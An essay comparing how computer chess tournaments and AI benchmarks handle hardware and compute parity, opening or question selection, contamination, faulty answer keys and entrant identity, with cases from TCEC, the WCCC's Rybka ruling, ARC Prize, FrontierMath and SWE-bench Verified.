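After surveying the programmers, the ICGA announced in September 2009 that it would hold two championships side by side. The WCCC again had no hardware limit. A new World Chess Software Championship (WCSC) used identical computers that the host lent to the players. ICGA's *Rules for the 18th World Computer-Chess Championship* (2010) gave each side 1 hour 45 minutes plus 15 seconds a move in the WCCC, and 45 minutes plus 15 seconds a move in the WCSC. A team could enter both for one fee.

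The 2015 results show why one title could not identify both the strongest combination of engine and hardware and the strongest engine on equal hardware. Jonny won the WCCC with seven points out of eight, using 2,400 cores. Komodo came second, half a point behind, with 24 cores. In the WCSC every engine had the same four-core machine, and ICGA's *21st World Computer Chess Championship (Software)* lists Jonny sixth out of eight. Jonny lost to Komodo, which it had beaten in the WCCC. Shredder, which had finished fifth in the WCCC, won the WCSC after a play-off.

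One game each way proves little, and hardware was not the only difference, since the WCSC also allowed less time. Still, the most likely explanation is that Jonny was a middling program with a very good way of using a very large computer. There is much support for the claim that Jonny was the strongest system entered in 2015, but not for the claim that it was the best chess program entered.

A big machine did not guarantee a win either. In 2010 Jonny ran on 800 cores, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *WCCC 2010*, but did not win. After the ICGA disqualified Rybka, the title went jointly to Rondo, with 32 cores, and Thinker, with four.

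The two events also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. ChessBase's *Komodo and Ginkgo are 2022 world champions* (2022) observes that the WCSC is no different from an event at home, since its hardware is quite standard. An outsider can therefore rerun it for the price of a computer. The WCCC allows unlimited hardware, so no private organiser can readily reproduce it, and outsiders largely have to rely on the record of what happened.

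### Engines built for different chips

Running two engines on identical machines is not neutral when they need different chips. Stockfish runs on a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer. Leela's neural network needs many simple calculations done at once, which a graphics processing unit (GPU) does well. In 2019 Chess.com ran a match with both engines on CPUs, which was not a fair test of Leela. *What if, SF and Leela were running on same hardware?* (Nay Lin Tun, 2019) reported that Stockfish was examining 100,000 positions for every one of Leela's. The first two games were still drawn, which suggests that positions per second is a poor way to compare engines of different designs.

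TCEC has instead given both kinds of engine the same time on different machines since Season 13. Its hardware has changed a good deal:

| Season | Machine for CPU engines | Machine for GPU engines |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (2018) | 44 cores, of which an engine could use 43 | 2 GTX 1080 Ti cards |
| 17 (2020) | 88 cores, 176 threads | Not ready when the season began |
| 20 (2020–21) | 88 cores, 176 threads | 4 V100 cards |
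| Before the upgrade for Season 28 | 52 cores, 104 threads | 2 A100 cards |
| 28 onwards (2025) | 256 cores, 512 threads | 8 RTX 5090 cards |

For Season 13 the organisers wanted a balanced way to compare the two kinds of engine. Chessdom's *TCEC Season 13* puts the GPU machine at about 35% of AlphaZero's power, measured in positions per second, citing experts in the tournament chat. In Season 17 TCEC kept the two kinds apart in the lower leagues, which avoided the comparison for most engines. *Season 17 starting* (2020) notes that they would meet only in the premier division and possibly the final, so the title still depended on the comparison.

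A sponsor provided the present machines. According to figures in Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025), the upgrade made the CPU machine four to five times as fast on a standard benchmark. The GPU machine got nearly 13 times as many cores and used about seven times as much power. If the upgrade favoured either engine, it was probably Leela. Yet Leela scored 43 points out of 100 against Stockfish in the Season 26 final, according to Leela Chess Zero's own record, and 42.5 in the Season 28 final. Both engines had changed between those seasons, so the two scores can't show how much the hardware affected the results.

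In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Schröder (2026) asked in February whether 512 threads against eight GPUs was fair to Leela. Another member, Vincent Lejeune, replied that it was unfair to Stockfish, because eight GPUs have 174,080 cores. Schröder rightly objected that a GPU core does far less than a CPU core. Jonathan Rosenthal compared power and price instead. The CPUs drew 720 watts and the GPUs 4,600, and refurbished CPUs sold for around $5,000, while the eight GPUs would cost about $20,000. Leela's advantage was therefore 340 to 1 when GPU cores were compared with CPU threads, but about 6 to 1 in watts. Rosenthal called it a comparison of apples and oranges, but could think of no measure by which TCEC favoured CPUs.

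People have tried to fix an exchange rate. The "Leela ratio" is

875 × (Leela's positions per second) / (Stockfish's positions per second)

The number 875 is Stockfish's speed in DeepMind's match divided by AlphaZero's, or 70 million positions a second over 80,000. A ratio of 1 means that the engines have the same relative speed as in that match. If Leela examines 40,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, the ratio is 0.5. This makes DeepMind's choice of hardware the standard of fairness. A contributor to *Usefulness of "Leela ratio"* (2019) called it "an arbitrary setting so that AlphaZero can beat Stockfish." The ratio also fails to separate the program from the hardware. If Leela's developers switch to a larger network that plays better but runs at half the speed, the ratio falls by half even though the hardware is the same.

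Uri Blass proposed measuring hardware by how fast the best possible software could do some chess task on it, such as finding the shortest checkmate. GPUs may do well at one task and badly at another, so somebody has to pick the task, a difficulty discussed in *about the term of equal hardware* (Blass, 2019). Measuring by watts or dollars has a milder form of the same problem. Both are real quantities that a buyer may care about, but an organiser who chooses watts will favour different chips from one who chooses purchase price.

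I think the best test organizers can do is choose a measure of equal resources, explain why they chose it, and then vary it. DeepMind did this when it cut AlphaZero's thinking time, which let readers compare the engines using whatever conversion between their hardware they thought was right.

Keeping the same machines also makes results easier to compare over time. Andrew Grant, an engine author, pointed out in the thread with Schröder that Chess.com had kept the same CPU and GPU machines for years. Even if the balance between them is arbitrary, it stays constant, so a change in the standings reflects a change in the programs. On those machines Leela had fallen from contending for first place to fifth in rapid games. TCEC's results are harder to compare across seasons because both its hardware and its time controls have changed. According to John Kominek's list in Domagała's thread, *TCEC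 S24 hardware ?*, each side had three hours plus 30 seconds a move in the Season 8 final but only 90 minutes plus five seconds a move in Season 17.

### Scaling the clock

If the machines are of one kind and differ only in speed, an arena can compensate with time, as CCRL does with its benchmark run. In the original version, a tester ran the engine Crafty on a fixed set of work and noted how many seconds it took. The reference machine took 48 seconds and allowed 40 minutes for 40 moves. A machine that took t seconds therefore allowed

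T = 40 × t/48 minutes

In CCRL's worked example, a computer that takes 55 seconds gets 45.8 minutes, rounded to 46. The fastest machine in the group at the time took 28 seconds, so its games ran at 40 moves in about 23 minutes. CCRL has since switched to a newer reference processor, a time control of 40 moves in 15 minutes, and Stockfish 10 as the benchmark.

Everyone has to use the same version and build of the benchmark program, because another build may run faster or slower. The original benchmark used only one core, however many the computer had, so an engine that could use four cores kept the benefit of the extra cores. CCRL treated this as part of the engine's strength.

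The method works only if a computer that runs the benchmark twice as fast also runs every other engine twice as fast. This is roughly true among similar CPUs, but not for an engine on a GPU, because Crafty can't measure how fast a graphics card runs a neural network. Testers who want to include Leela have to use judgement instead. SP-CC's *Lc0 or other GPU-Neural Nets versus Stockfish 15.1 testing* gives Leela two minutes a game and Stockfish one, after comparing the speeds on the tester's own computer with those at TCEC. The home test therefore reproduces whatever balance TCEC had between the two engines.

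### Crashes and lost time

A tournament that gives engines equal time also needs rules for what happens when an engine stops working. TCEC's rules around Season 14 distinguished between faults of the engine and faults of the organiser. If an engine ran out of time, it lost without a replay. If the tournament server froze, the game normally started again. If the remote GPU machine lost its connection, an administrator decided what to do. Strict time rules can affect even a final. *Season 28 superfinal games 21-30* (2025) calls Leela's loss on time in one game "very unexpected."

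TCEC used to annul all the games of an engine that crashed three times, but had dropped this rule by Season 20. In that season's qualifying league, the newcomer Koivisto crashed in seven of its 12 games and won the other five. According to *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20*, it would have been promoted if the last game of the league had gone differently. Its score over all 12 games was 42%, which is what a user would have got from the program that day. Its score without the crashes was 100%, which suggests how well it might play once its author fixed the bug. TCEC's older rules handled this sensibly by counting such losses in the standings but leaving games lost on time, stalls and disconnections out of the ratings.

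Chess.com's 2018 rules were more forgiving. As Pete described them, an engine that crashed in a winning position got a draw, and one that crashed in a clearly drawn position lost.

It can be hard to tell whose fault a failure is. During that same Chess.com event, five engines were taking more than a second over searches that normally took less than a millionth of a second. Grant, quoted in kranium's *Chess.com 2018 computer chess championship* (2018), blamed the operating system for locking the engines out of the processor, though the problem looked like a bug in the engines. In the Season 29 final at TCEC, spectators noticed that Reckless was running at about half the speed it had shown in the previous division, which nobody would have caught if TCEC had published only the moves. The probable cause was a newer version of the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program.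 Chessdom's *When Code Meets Class* reports that both teams agreed to rebuild the same version of Reckless and restart from game 1.

### The cost of a model's score

Frontier models present the same problem with inference compute. The best-known example is by now history. In December 2024 the organisation ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3, which was then unreleased, on 100 puzzles that it had kept from the public. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. ARC Prize reported two results:

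| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sampled for each puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens used in all | 33 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time for each puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

The higher setting used about 172 times as much compute and scored 11.8 percentage points higher. That is a little over seven doublings of compute, so each doubling added an average of about 1.6 points. With only two measurements, one can't tell whether the gain was steady or came mostly at the start.

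The model did 172 times as much work in only about ten times as long because it could work on many answers in parallel, so a time limit would hardly have restrained it. Equal thinking time is a reasonable rule when the machines are fixed, as in the WCSC, but a company that can rent more computers can get around it, much as Jonny's team did with 2,400 cores. An evaluator who wants parity has to limit total compute or a proxy for it.

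ARC Prize set a limit of $10,000 per run for its public leaderboard, which the lower setting met and the higher one exceeded. The leaderboard now plots models' scores against their cost per task. ARC Prize also runs a contest in which every program gets the same machine and the same number of hours, with no internet access. Together, the leaderboard and the contest resemble the ICGA's two titles.

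Dollars are an unreliable unit, though. ARC Prize first put the lower setting at about $20 a puzzle and later raised its estimate roughly tenfold. OpenAI had not set a price for the model, so the estimate depended on which other model was used as a guide. Even a published price is a business decision that can change overnight. Tokens are stable but have the same weakness as positions per second, because a large model does far more computation per token than a small one. I would want a report to give both dollars and tokens, along with the number of attempts and how the system chose its final answer.

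MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Its two divisions are a formal version of the two-title solution. In the closed division, all entrants must use the same reference model, or an equivalent, and reach a set accuracy. This is the reverse of the WCSC, because it holds the program fixed to compare the machines. The open division lets entrants change the model, so they can show improvements that the closed rules would forbid, but their results are harder to compare.

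### Budgets, timeouts and failed requests

Evaluators of frontier models have started to write rules like TCEC's into their software. Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, lets an evaluator cap the tokens, messages or time for each task. If the model reaches a cap, the task ends, much as a chess game ends when an engine runs out of time, and Inspect scores whatever the model has produced. Inspect can also exclude time spent waiting for an overloaded server from the time limit, and it can retry a task after a technical error.

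Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong, and the developer's online service drops the other 30 requests. The model's score is 60% if the failures count against it and 86% if they don't. As with Koivisto, the evaluator should report both scores, how many requests failed, and who decided to repeat them. Repeating only the failed requests is harmless if the service dropped them at random, but less so if they failed because the model had been reasoning for an hour, since those are likely to be the hard questions.

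A slow server can also cause a timeout, and the evaluator can't tell from the score alone why the model timed out. If the evaluator logs the model's tokens per second, a sudden drop will be visible, just as Reckless's loss of speed was.

### A score that costs 172 times as much

An arena can treat both scores as legitimate for a model like o3, whose best score costs more than a hundred times as much as its ordinary one. The expensive run is the right evidence that AI can now do something it couldn't do before, for the same reason that Levy left Go without a limit. But it can't show that one model is better than another until the rival has had the same budget.

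If a rival scored 80% at the lower budget, it would beat o3's 75.7% for anyone limited to that budget, even though o3 has the higher headline figure. With 172 times the compute, the rival might improve further or gain almost nothing. Richardson's point about processors applies here, because making good use of more compute is an achievement that should count in the result. The evaluator should run both models at both budgets and report any change in their order.

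The difficulty is the cost. ARC Prize first estimated that the lower setting cost about $2,000 for all 100 puzzles, which an independent group could afford to repeat. The higher setting cost 172 times as much, or nearly $350,000, and the revised estimate is about ten times higher.

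## Chosen openings and unseen test questions

Equal hardware is of little use if two engines keep playing the same game. In a 100-game TCEC test between leading engines, 88% of the games fell into five of the 500 codes that chess players use to classify openings. Many engines answer the same position the same way every time, so the later games of such a match mostly repeat the earlier ones.

A known starting point also rewards developers who prepare for it, and the WCCC treated this preparation as part of the contest. *The future of computer chess tournaments* explains that the event looked for the best chess-playing entity, whether its strength came from software, hardware or a database of openings. In 2023 the participants refused to play the whole tournament without their opening books. They agreed to use preselected positions only in play-offs, with the books switched off so that nobody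 could repeat a win from an earlier round.

Balanced positions also lead to draws. Engines usually rate the normal starting position at +0.15 to +0.20 for White, where 1.00 is roughly the value of a pawn. From balanced positions, TCEC expects closely matched engines with plenty of time to draw nearly 90% of their games. In 2023 Jonny, whose book contained only main lines, drew every game, even against opponents with weaker hardware. In a small comparison from that year's speed championship, most of the decisive games in the 12 regular rounds, played with books, came from operator errors or technical faults. In the extra rounds, played from preselected positions, four of the 12 games had a winner, and none of those wins came from such errors or faults.

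### How TCEC chooses its positions

Nelson Hernandez, who keeps a large private database of human and engine games, chooses the positions for TCEC's leagues. Jeroen Noomen, a former opening-book consultant for the engines Rebel and Rybka, chooses them for the Superfinal. TCEC's openings FAQ gives these details:

| Stage | Length of opening | Positions in the book | Usual advantage to one side | Same book next season |
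|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying League | 4 moves | 557 | No deliberate bias | Yes |
| League 2 | 6 moves | 629 | No deliberate bias | Yes |
| League 1 | 8 moves | 1,000 | 0.40 to 0.65 | Yes |
| Premier League | 8 moves | 1,000 | 0.50 to 0.80 | Yes |
| Superfinal | Varies | 50 | High, sometimes above 1.00 | No |

For the two lowest leagues, Hernandez wanted a wide variety of openings, a draw rate below 80%, and few pairs in which the same colour wins both games. He left out positions where the next move was obvious or the engines were about to exchange pieces. Stronger engines defend better, so the higher leagues start from less balanced positions. Noomen relies more on his own chess knowledge. He uses engines to remove drawish lines, looks for positions that give both sides several options, and aims for a draw rate of 65 to 80%.

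A determined engine author could collect the league positions from past games, but preparing for all 1,000 would be a lot of work for little gain, because an engine meets only a few of them each season. An author who knew the 50 Superfinal positions in advance could prepare for every game, so it makes sense that Noomen writes a new set each season.

### How a game pair cancels the bias

Suppose two equal engines play an opening in which White wins 60% of the games and draws the rest. White's expected score is 0.6 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8 points. If the engines played the opening only once, whichever had White would look far stronger. TCEC therefore has them play it twice, with colours reversed. Each engine's expected score is then 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 point out of two, so the opening's bias cancels out.

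Now suppose A is slightly stronger. With White it wins 70% of the time and draws 30%, so it expects 0.85 points. With Black it draws half the time and loses half the time, so it expects 0.25. A therefore expects 1.10 points from the pair and B expects 0.90. The opening still favours White as much as before, but the difference of 0.20 comes only from A's greater strength. In an actual pair, A might win with White and draw with Black, winning the pair 1½ to ½.

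Some openings can't show which engine is stronger, even when the engines play them twice with colours reversed. If the opening is lost for Black, both engines win with White, and if it is a dead draw, both games are drawn. Either way the pair ends 1–1, however much stronger one engine is. Openings that are lost for Black may be why AlphaZero's lead was smaller from TCEC's positions. Benchmarks have a similar problem, because a question that every model solves, or that none solves, can't show which model is better.

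Benchmarks, however, have no equivalent of reversed colours. An evaluator can give every model the same questions, but if those questions happen to suit one model's training, the evaluator can only use a broader set of questions or questions by different authors.

TCEC concedes that few engines would reach most of its positions by choice. A Superfinal therefore measures how well an engine attacks and defends in positions that somebody else picked, but it is a poor measure of how well the engine chooses an opening. That suits users who want to analyse arbitrary positions, but those who want the engine that does best from move one would learn more from an event with opening books, despite the draws.

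### Contamination, preparation and tuning

Leela's training against itself is ordinary preparation, because the skill it gains carries over to new positions. If an engine's author got Noomen's 50 positions early and stored the best replies, the engine would gain points only in that match. The equivalent for a model is contamination by the test's questions or answers.

A developer can also tune a system to the style of a test without seeing any of the questions. An engine's author might train it mostly on lopsided openings because TCEC uses them. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, call the equivalent for language models "data bias", meaning that the training data match the format and subject matter of a known test. They cite studies in which models did well on GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, but significantly worse on altered versions. New questions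 in the same format would show whether a model had memorised the answers, but an evaluator has to change the format too to detect tuning.

Ordinary preparation can look suspicious when a model has been trained on almost everything. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 49 with web search and 46 without it. Many of the problems needed detailed formulas from research papers, so Chandra and colleagues concluded that the leading models had memorised much of the literature. A physicist who knows the literature isn't cheating, and as far as the researchers knew, the answers were not public. But they couldn't rule out a leak, because some contributors had used AI tools while working out their solutions.

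### FrontierMath and o3

The best-known dispute over access to test questions concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software checks it against an answer key. Epoch AI kept nearly all the problems private to prevent contamination.

OpenAI, however, had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see both the questions and the solutions, apart from a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the questions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement and did not receive it until shortly before OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known the details.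 In its reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train on the material. (A later section deals with the funding as a conflict of interest.)

OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when most rival models scored around 2%. In April 2025, after o3's release, Epoch AI ran its own test and found that o3 scored about 10%, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3*. The two tests differed in several ways.

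One difference may be the set of problems, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180, whereas Epoch AI used 290. This can't easily account for the whole gap. The released o3's score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. If the 290 included all of the earlier 180, o3 solved at most 29 of those, or 16%.

The released o3 also differed from the version tested in December. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised it to be cheaper and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that ARC Prize also found the released o3 significantly weaker than the December version on ARC Prize's own puzzles. This supports Zhou's explanation.

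Epoch AI also suggested that OpenAI had used a more powerful scaffold or more inference compute. This is plausible, given how much compute OpenAI had used for o3's higher score on the ARC puzzles. Nobody outside the company can separate the effect of compute from that of the change of model without OpenAI's logs.

The gap is poor evidence of contamination, which many readers suspected instead. OpenAI had access to most of the questions in Epoch AI's test, so if it had trained o3 on the answers, the April score should have risen as well. For the same reason, the April score can't rule out contamination. The best check would have been to compare o3's score on the 50 held-out problems with its score on the rest, though with so few problems only a large difference would have meant much.

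In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer complained that Epoch AI's statements about these held-out problems were muddled, and predicted that OpenAI would not allow an independent assessment of o3. His prediction was too pessimistic about the released model, which Epoch AI tested, but he was right that the statements were muddled. Epoch AI's forum reply called the held-out set "unseen-by-OpenAI", while its official clarification said OpenAI would receive the questions. The difference matters because a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to answer them.

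Any test run on a developer's own servers reveals the questions to that developer. Epoch AI avoided this with one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, by running it on another company's servers. This is possible only when the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the weights of most of the strongest models are unpublished.

### A retired test and two newer ones

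SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, shows what can happen when a test is entirely public. Each task comes from a bug that programmers had already fixed in open-source software, so the fixes were on the internet before the test existed. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

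OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. One required a parameter with a particular name that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to probe GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google about the tasks. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Google's model did so when given only a task's identification number.

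The marking was also faulty. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that o3 often failed, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some automatic tests rejected correct fixes because a function had the wrong name, and others checked for features that the task description never mentioned. If a model without inside knowledge fails all 82, it can score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement, and a score of 95% would have been better evidence of contamination than of skill.

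Evaluators can replace old questions with newer ones, as Noomen does. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% for Astra and 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the models might have read about the older vulnerabilities, OpenAI built another version from vulnerabilities of June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. (OpenAI briefly gave Sol's score as 11.5%, which came from a setting that customers could not buy, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*.)

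Astra kept its lead on the new questions, so memory of old vulnerabilities alone can't explain why it beat Sol. The lower scores may be due to contamination of the old test, harder questions in the new one, or both. An evaluator could separate these causes by running both versions on a model whose training ended before any of the vulnerabilities became public. If that model also does much worse on the new version, the new questions are probably harder.

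Unsolved problems are a safer choice because they have no known answer to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected as both important and difficult. For each problem, a model has a $300 budget to write a formal proof or disproof that a proof checker accepts. Astra solved two, and the four other models tested solved none.

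Two days after Epoch AI published these results, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. OpenAI has access to part of FrontierMath, so some of that score may reflect memory. That doubt does not apply to Astra's solutions to the two Erdős problems, which are strong evidence that it can do new mathematics. The low score of 3% is partly due to the requirement for a formal proof. For another Erdős problem, an 18-page human-readable proof became 1.2 million lines in formal language. The test will also become less useful as people publish solutions, so Epoch AI plans to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training ended.

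### When the answer key is wrong

A chess game needs no answer key because the rules define checkmate, but a benchmark usually relies on a key written by experts, who make mistakes. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's physics answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer proved right in every such case. On a 50-problem test, three wrong answers in the key would have lowered Astra's score from 98% to 92%.

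Faulty answer keys hurt the strongest models most, because those models lose points for correct answers to problems that weaker models would have failed anyway. As models improve, bad questions make up a growing share of their apparent failures, so what looks like a limit to AI may come from errors in the benchmark.

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, had more faulty problems than first estimated. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) cited an original estimate that 7% of the problems were faulty, and conservatively assumed 10%. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June the organization corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose, but the ranking of the models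 stayed broadly the same, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, from the news index Backlist. The old scores were therefore more reliable for ranking the models than for measuring how much mathematics each could do.

Rechecking only the answers that a model seems to get wrong can bias the results, because corrections can then raise the model's score but never lower it. An evaluator should also recheck some of the answers that match the key, and ask the expert to compare the model's solution with the key's without knowing which is which. The risk of bias is small in a test like TheoPhysEval, where the answers are hard to guess, so a model is unlikely to match an incorrect answer in the key by chance.

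A faulty answer key can help detect contamination. If a model gives the same wrong number as the key, it may have seen the key, although it could also have made the same mistake as the expert who wrote it. Epoch AI could look for such matches in old runs on problems whose answers it has since corrected.

### Can anyone check a secret test?

Keeping the questions secret protects against contamination, but readers then cannot judge whether the questions are fair or the answers correct. Bansal and Maini add that some companies that run private tests also sell training data to the developers they rank. They simulated this with two models of nearly equal rating, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of the staff of two such companies. They trained one copy of a smaller model on each model's answers, then had GPT-4o and Claude judge both copies. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers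 61% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 51% of the time. This involved no leaked test questions, so a company could favour its customers this way without meaning to. The experiment tested judgements of which answer is better, so it matters less for tests with numerical answers.

Organisers can answer the objection by publishing the questions after the test. Each Superfinal position becomes public as soon as the engines play it, and anyone can then complain that it was unfair. Chandra and colleagues published all 50 of their problems with their results. But future models may train on published questions, so organisers have to write new ones. Noomen can produce 50 openings a season, but writing 50 research-level problems takes dozens of experts.

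Outside reviewers can examine the questions without making them public. Their approval is some evidence that the questions are sound, but reviewers can miss faults. Three engineers had independently reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and OpenAI later found 82 faulty ones.

An organiser can publish a sample of the test questions and keep the rest unseen. Epoch AI has published 12 FrontierMath problems, along with logs of models attempting them, so readers can see what the questions are like and how the marking works. One of the public problems contained an error, and several models had given the right answer to the question as printed. A sample can mislead if the organiser picks the best problems for it, so a random draw would give readers a fairer idea of the rest.

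Publishing every question does not guarantee accuracy either. FrontierMath's errors went largely uncorrected for 19 months while most of its problems were secret, but SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI reported that at least 16% of its tasks were faulty. In both cases, a large, deliberate review revealed the errors. An organiser who replaces part of a test each year could pay for such a review of the retired questions and publish them with corrected answers, while keeping the questions still in use secret.

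## Whether the entrant tested is the one claimed

Part of the gap between o3's two FrontierMath scores probably arose because OpenAI changed the model between the announcement and the release. Better questions and equal hardware can't prevent such a change. An organiser also has to check an entrant's identity (whether the version tested is the one that somebody announced or sells) and its originality (whether it is its authors' own work).

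An entrant's originality is separate from its identity, meaning whether the version tested is the one its seller ships. A renamed copy of Stockfish may be exactly the program its seller ships, while a wholly original engine may compete in a special build that no customer can get. Chess programmers have argued mostly about originality. For frontier models, identity matters more to whether a score is meaningful to a reader.

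### Rule 2 of the world championship

Rule 2 of the WCCC required every program to be "the original work of the entering developers." A team whose code included or derived from game-playing code written by others had to name them, or the source of the code, when it entered. The tournament director could reject a close derivative after taking expert advice, and could demand a listing of all the game-related code running on the system.

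*Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, which Levy co-wrote with Van den Herik, Plaat and others, describes three earlier disqualifications. In 1989 the organisers of a microcomputer championship removed Quickstep after four rounds because it was an unauthorised version of another program. In 2003 List's programmer refused to show his code and had to leave the tournament. In 2006 two experts separately inspected LION++ and concluded that it was not original work. Its programmers had credited Fabien Letouzey, who wrote the engine Fruit, but only in comments inside the program, because they had misunderstood where the rule required the names to appear. The ICGA excluded LION++ and let the team come back later with a different program.

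### The case against Rybka

Vasik Rajlich's engine Rybka won the WCCC every year from 2007 to 2010. He first released it publicly in December 2005, about six months after Letouzey published the source code of Fruit 2.1. Fruit's licence let anyone reuse the code if they published their own program on the same terms. Rajlich did not publish Rybka's code, though he said in a December 2005 interview that he went through Fruit's code "forwards and backwards and took many things."

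In March 2011 Letouzey and other programmers made a formal complaint. The ICGA set up a 34-member panel run by Robert Hyatt, Mark Lefler and Harvey Williamson. The panel had no source code for Rybka, so it worked backwards from the program files that users had downloaded or bought, which contain only machine instructions.

The panel's main evidence came from the evaluation function. Fruit and Rybka both used piece-square tables, which give a piece a small bonus or penalty depending on where it stands. The panel found that the same formulas could produce both engines' tables for every piece except the king, where the formulas were only similar. Rybka also counted piece mobility and attacks around a king as Fruit did, and it checked for the same pawn weaknesses. A few such matches would mean little, because engines share a lot of common chess knowledge, but the panel argued that nearly the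 whole function matched.

The investigators also found large blocks of code from Hyatt's engine Crafty in an early Rybka, including obsolete code that Hyatt had left in by accident. Two programmers can independently have the same good idea, but they are unlikely to leave in the same useless code, so this is better evidence of copying than the overlap with Fruit. However, that version of Rybka was apparently older than any that Rajlich entered in the WCCC.

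Another clue came from Strelka, an engine that appeared in 2007. Rajlich said that Strelka 2.0 was obviously a clone of Rybka 1.0. Letouzey, who examined Strelka's code without knowing about that remark, judged it a complete rewrite of Fruit with some original ideas added. If both were right, much of Rybka came from Fruit. But Strelka also used many of Fruit's function names, which its author could hardly have got from Rybka's program file. This weakens the clue, because he may have worked from both engines.

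All sixteen panel members who voted did so against Rajlich. In June 2011 the ICGA's executive unanimously found that he had plagiarised both programs. *Rybka Disqualified and Banned from World Computer Chess Championships* (Levy, 2011) announced that the ICGA had annulled Rybka's results, banned Rajlich for life and demanded that he return his trophies and prize money.

| WCCC | Rybka's original place | Version entered | Did the panel analyse it? | Title after the ruling |
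|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Shared 2nd | A version of Rybka 2.0 | Yes, or close relatives | Unchanged |
| 2007 | 1st | 2.3.2a or close to it | Yes | Zappa |
| 2008 | 1st | Newer | Not extensively | Hiarcs |
| 2009 | 1st | Newer | Not extensively | Junior, Shredder and Deep Sjeng |
| 2010 | 1st | Newer | Not extensively | Rondo and Thinker |

Levy's announcement stated that Rajlich had broken rule 2 on all five occasions. In an interview the next year, ChessBase's *ICGA/Rybka controversy* (2012), Levy acknowledged that the ICGA had not analysed the newer versions extensively. He argued that an earlier ban would have kept them out anyway. That argument may justify taking the titles away, but it is not evidence that the 2008 to 2010 entries contained anything from Fruit.

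The investigators were not even sure which version of Rybka had played in 2007, and had to ask Rajlich whether 2.3.2a was a fair approximation of it. He confirmed that it was. The complainants had wanted the ICGA to keep a copy of every program that played. In 2013 the ICGA instead revised its rule to require developers to keep their source code for a year, and to let the tournament director demand a working copy and test it for similarity. The revised rule also allowed teams to include other people's code or data if they had the legal right to use it and named the source.

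### What remains in dispute

*A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part four)* (Riis, 2012) is the fullest defence of Rajlich. Søren Riis, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London and a moderator of the Rybka forum, objected above all to pages in the ICGA's report that set Fruit's code beside code labelled as Rybka's. Nobody, including Rajlich, had kept Rybka's original code from that period. The investigators had written the Rybka column themselves, so that it would produce Rybka's tables while looking as much like Fruit as possible. Hyatt himself called it "imaginary" in a forum post that Riis quotes. The report called the code a functional equivalent, but Riis reasonably argued that many readers would think it was Rybka's actual code. He added that every value in Rybka's tables differed from Fruit's.

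Levy replied that the case had never been about word-for-word copying. Rybka and Fruit represented the board differently, so anyone moving code between them would have had to change it, and retyped or converted code was still derived code. Hyatt gave similar examples in a later forum thread, *FIDE Rules on ICGA*, saying that a programmer would break rule 2 by writing a new engine with an old one's code open as a template, or by translating an engine into another programming language.

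ChessBase asked Levy how many borrowed lines a programmer had to declare, and he would not give a number. He said that copying a whole procedure for evaluating pawns was too much, while a single clever line would probably go unnoticed. That left programmers to guess where the limit was, though by Levy's account nobody on the panel considered Rajlich's case borderline.

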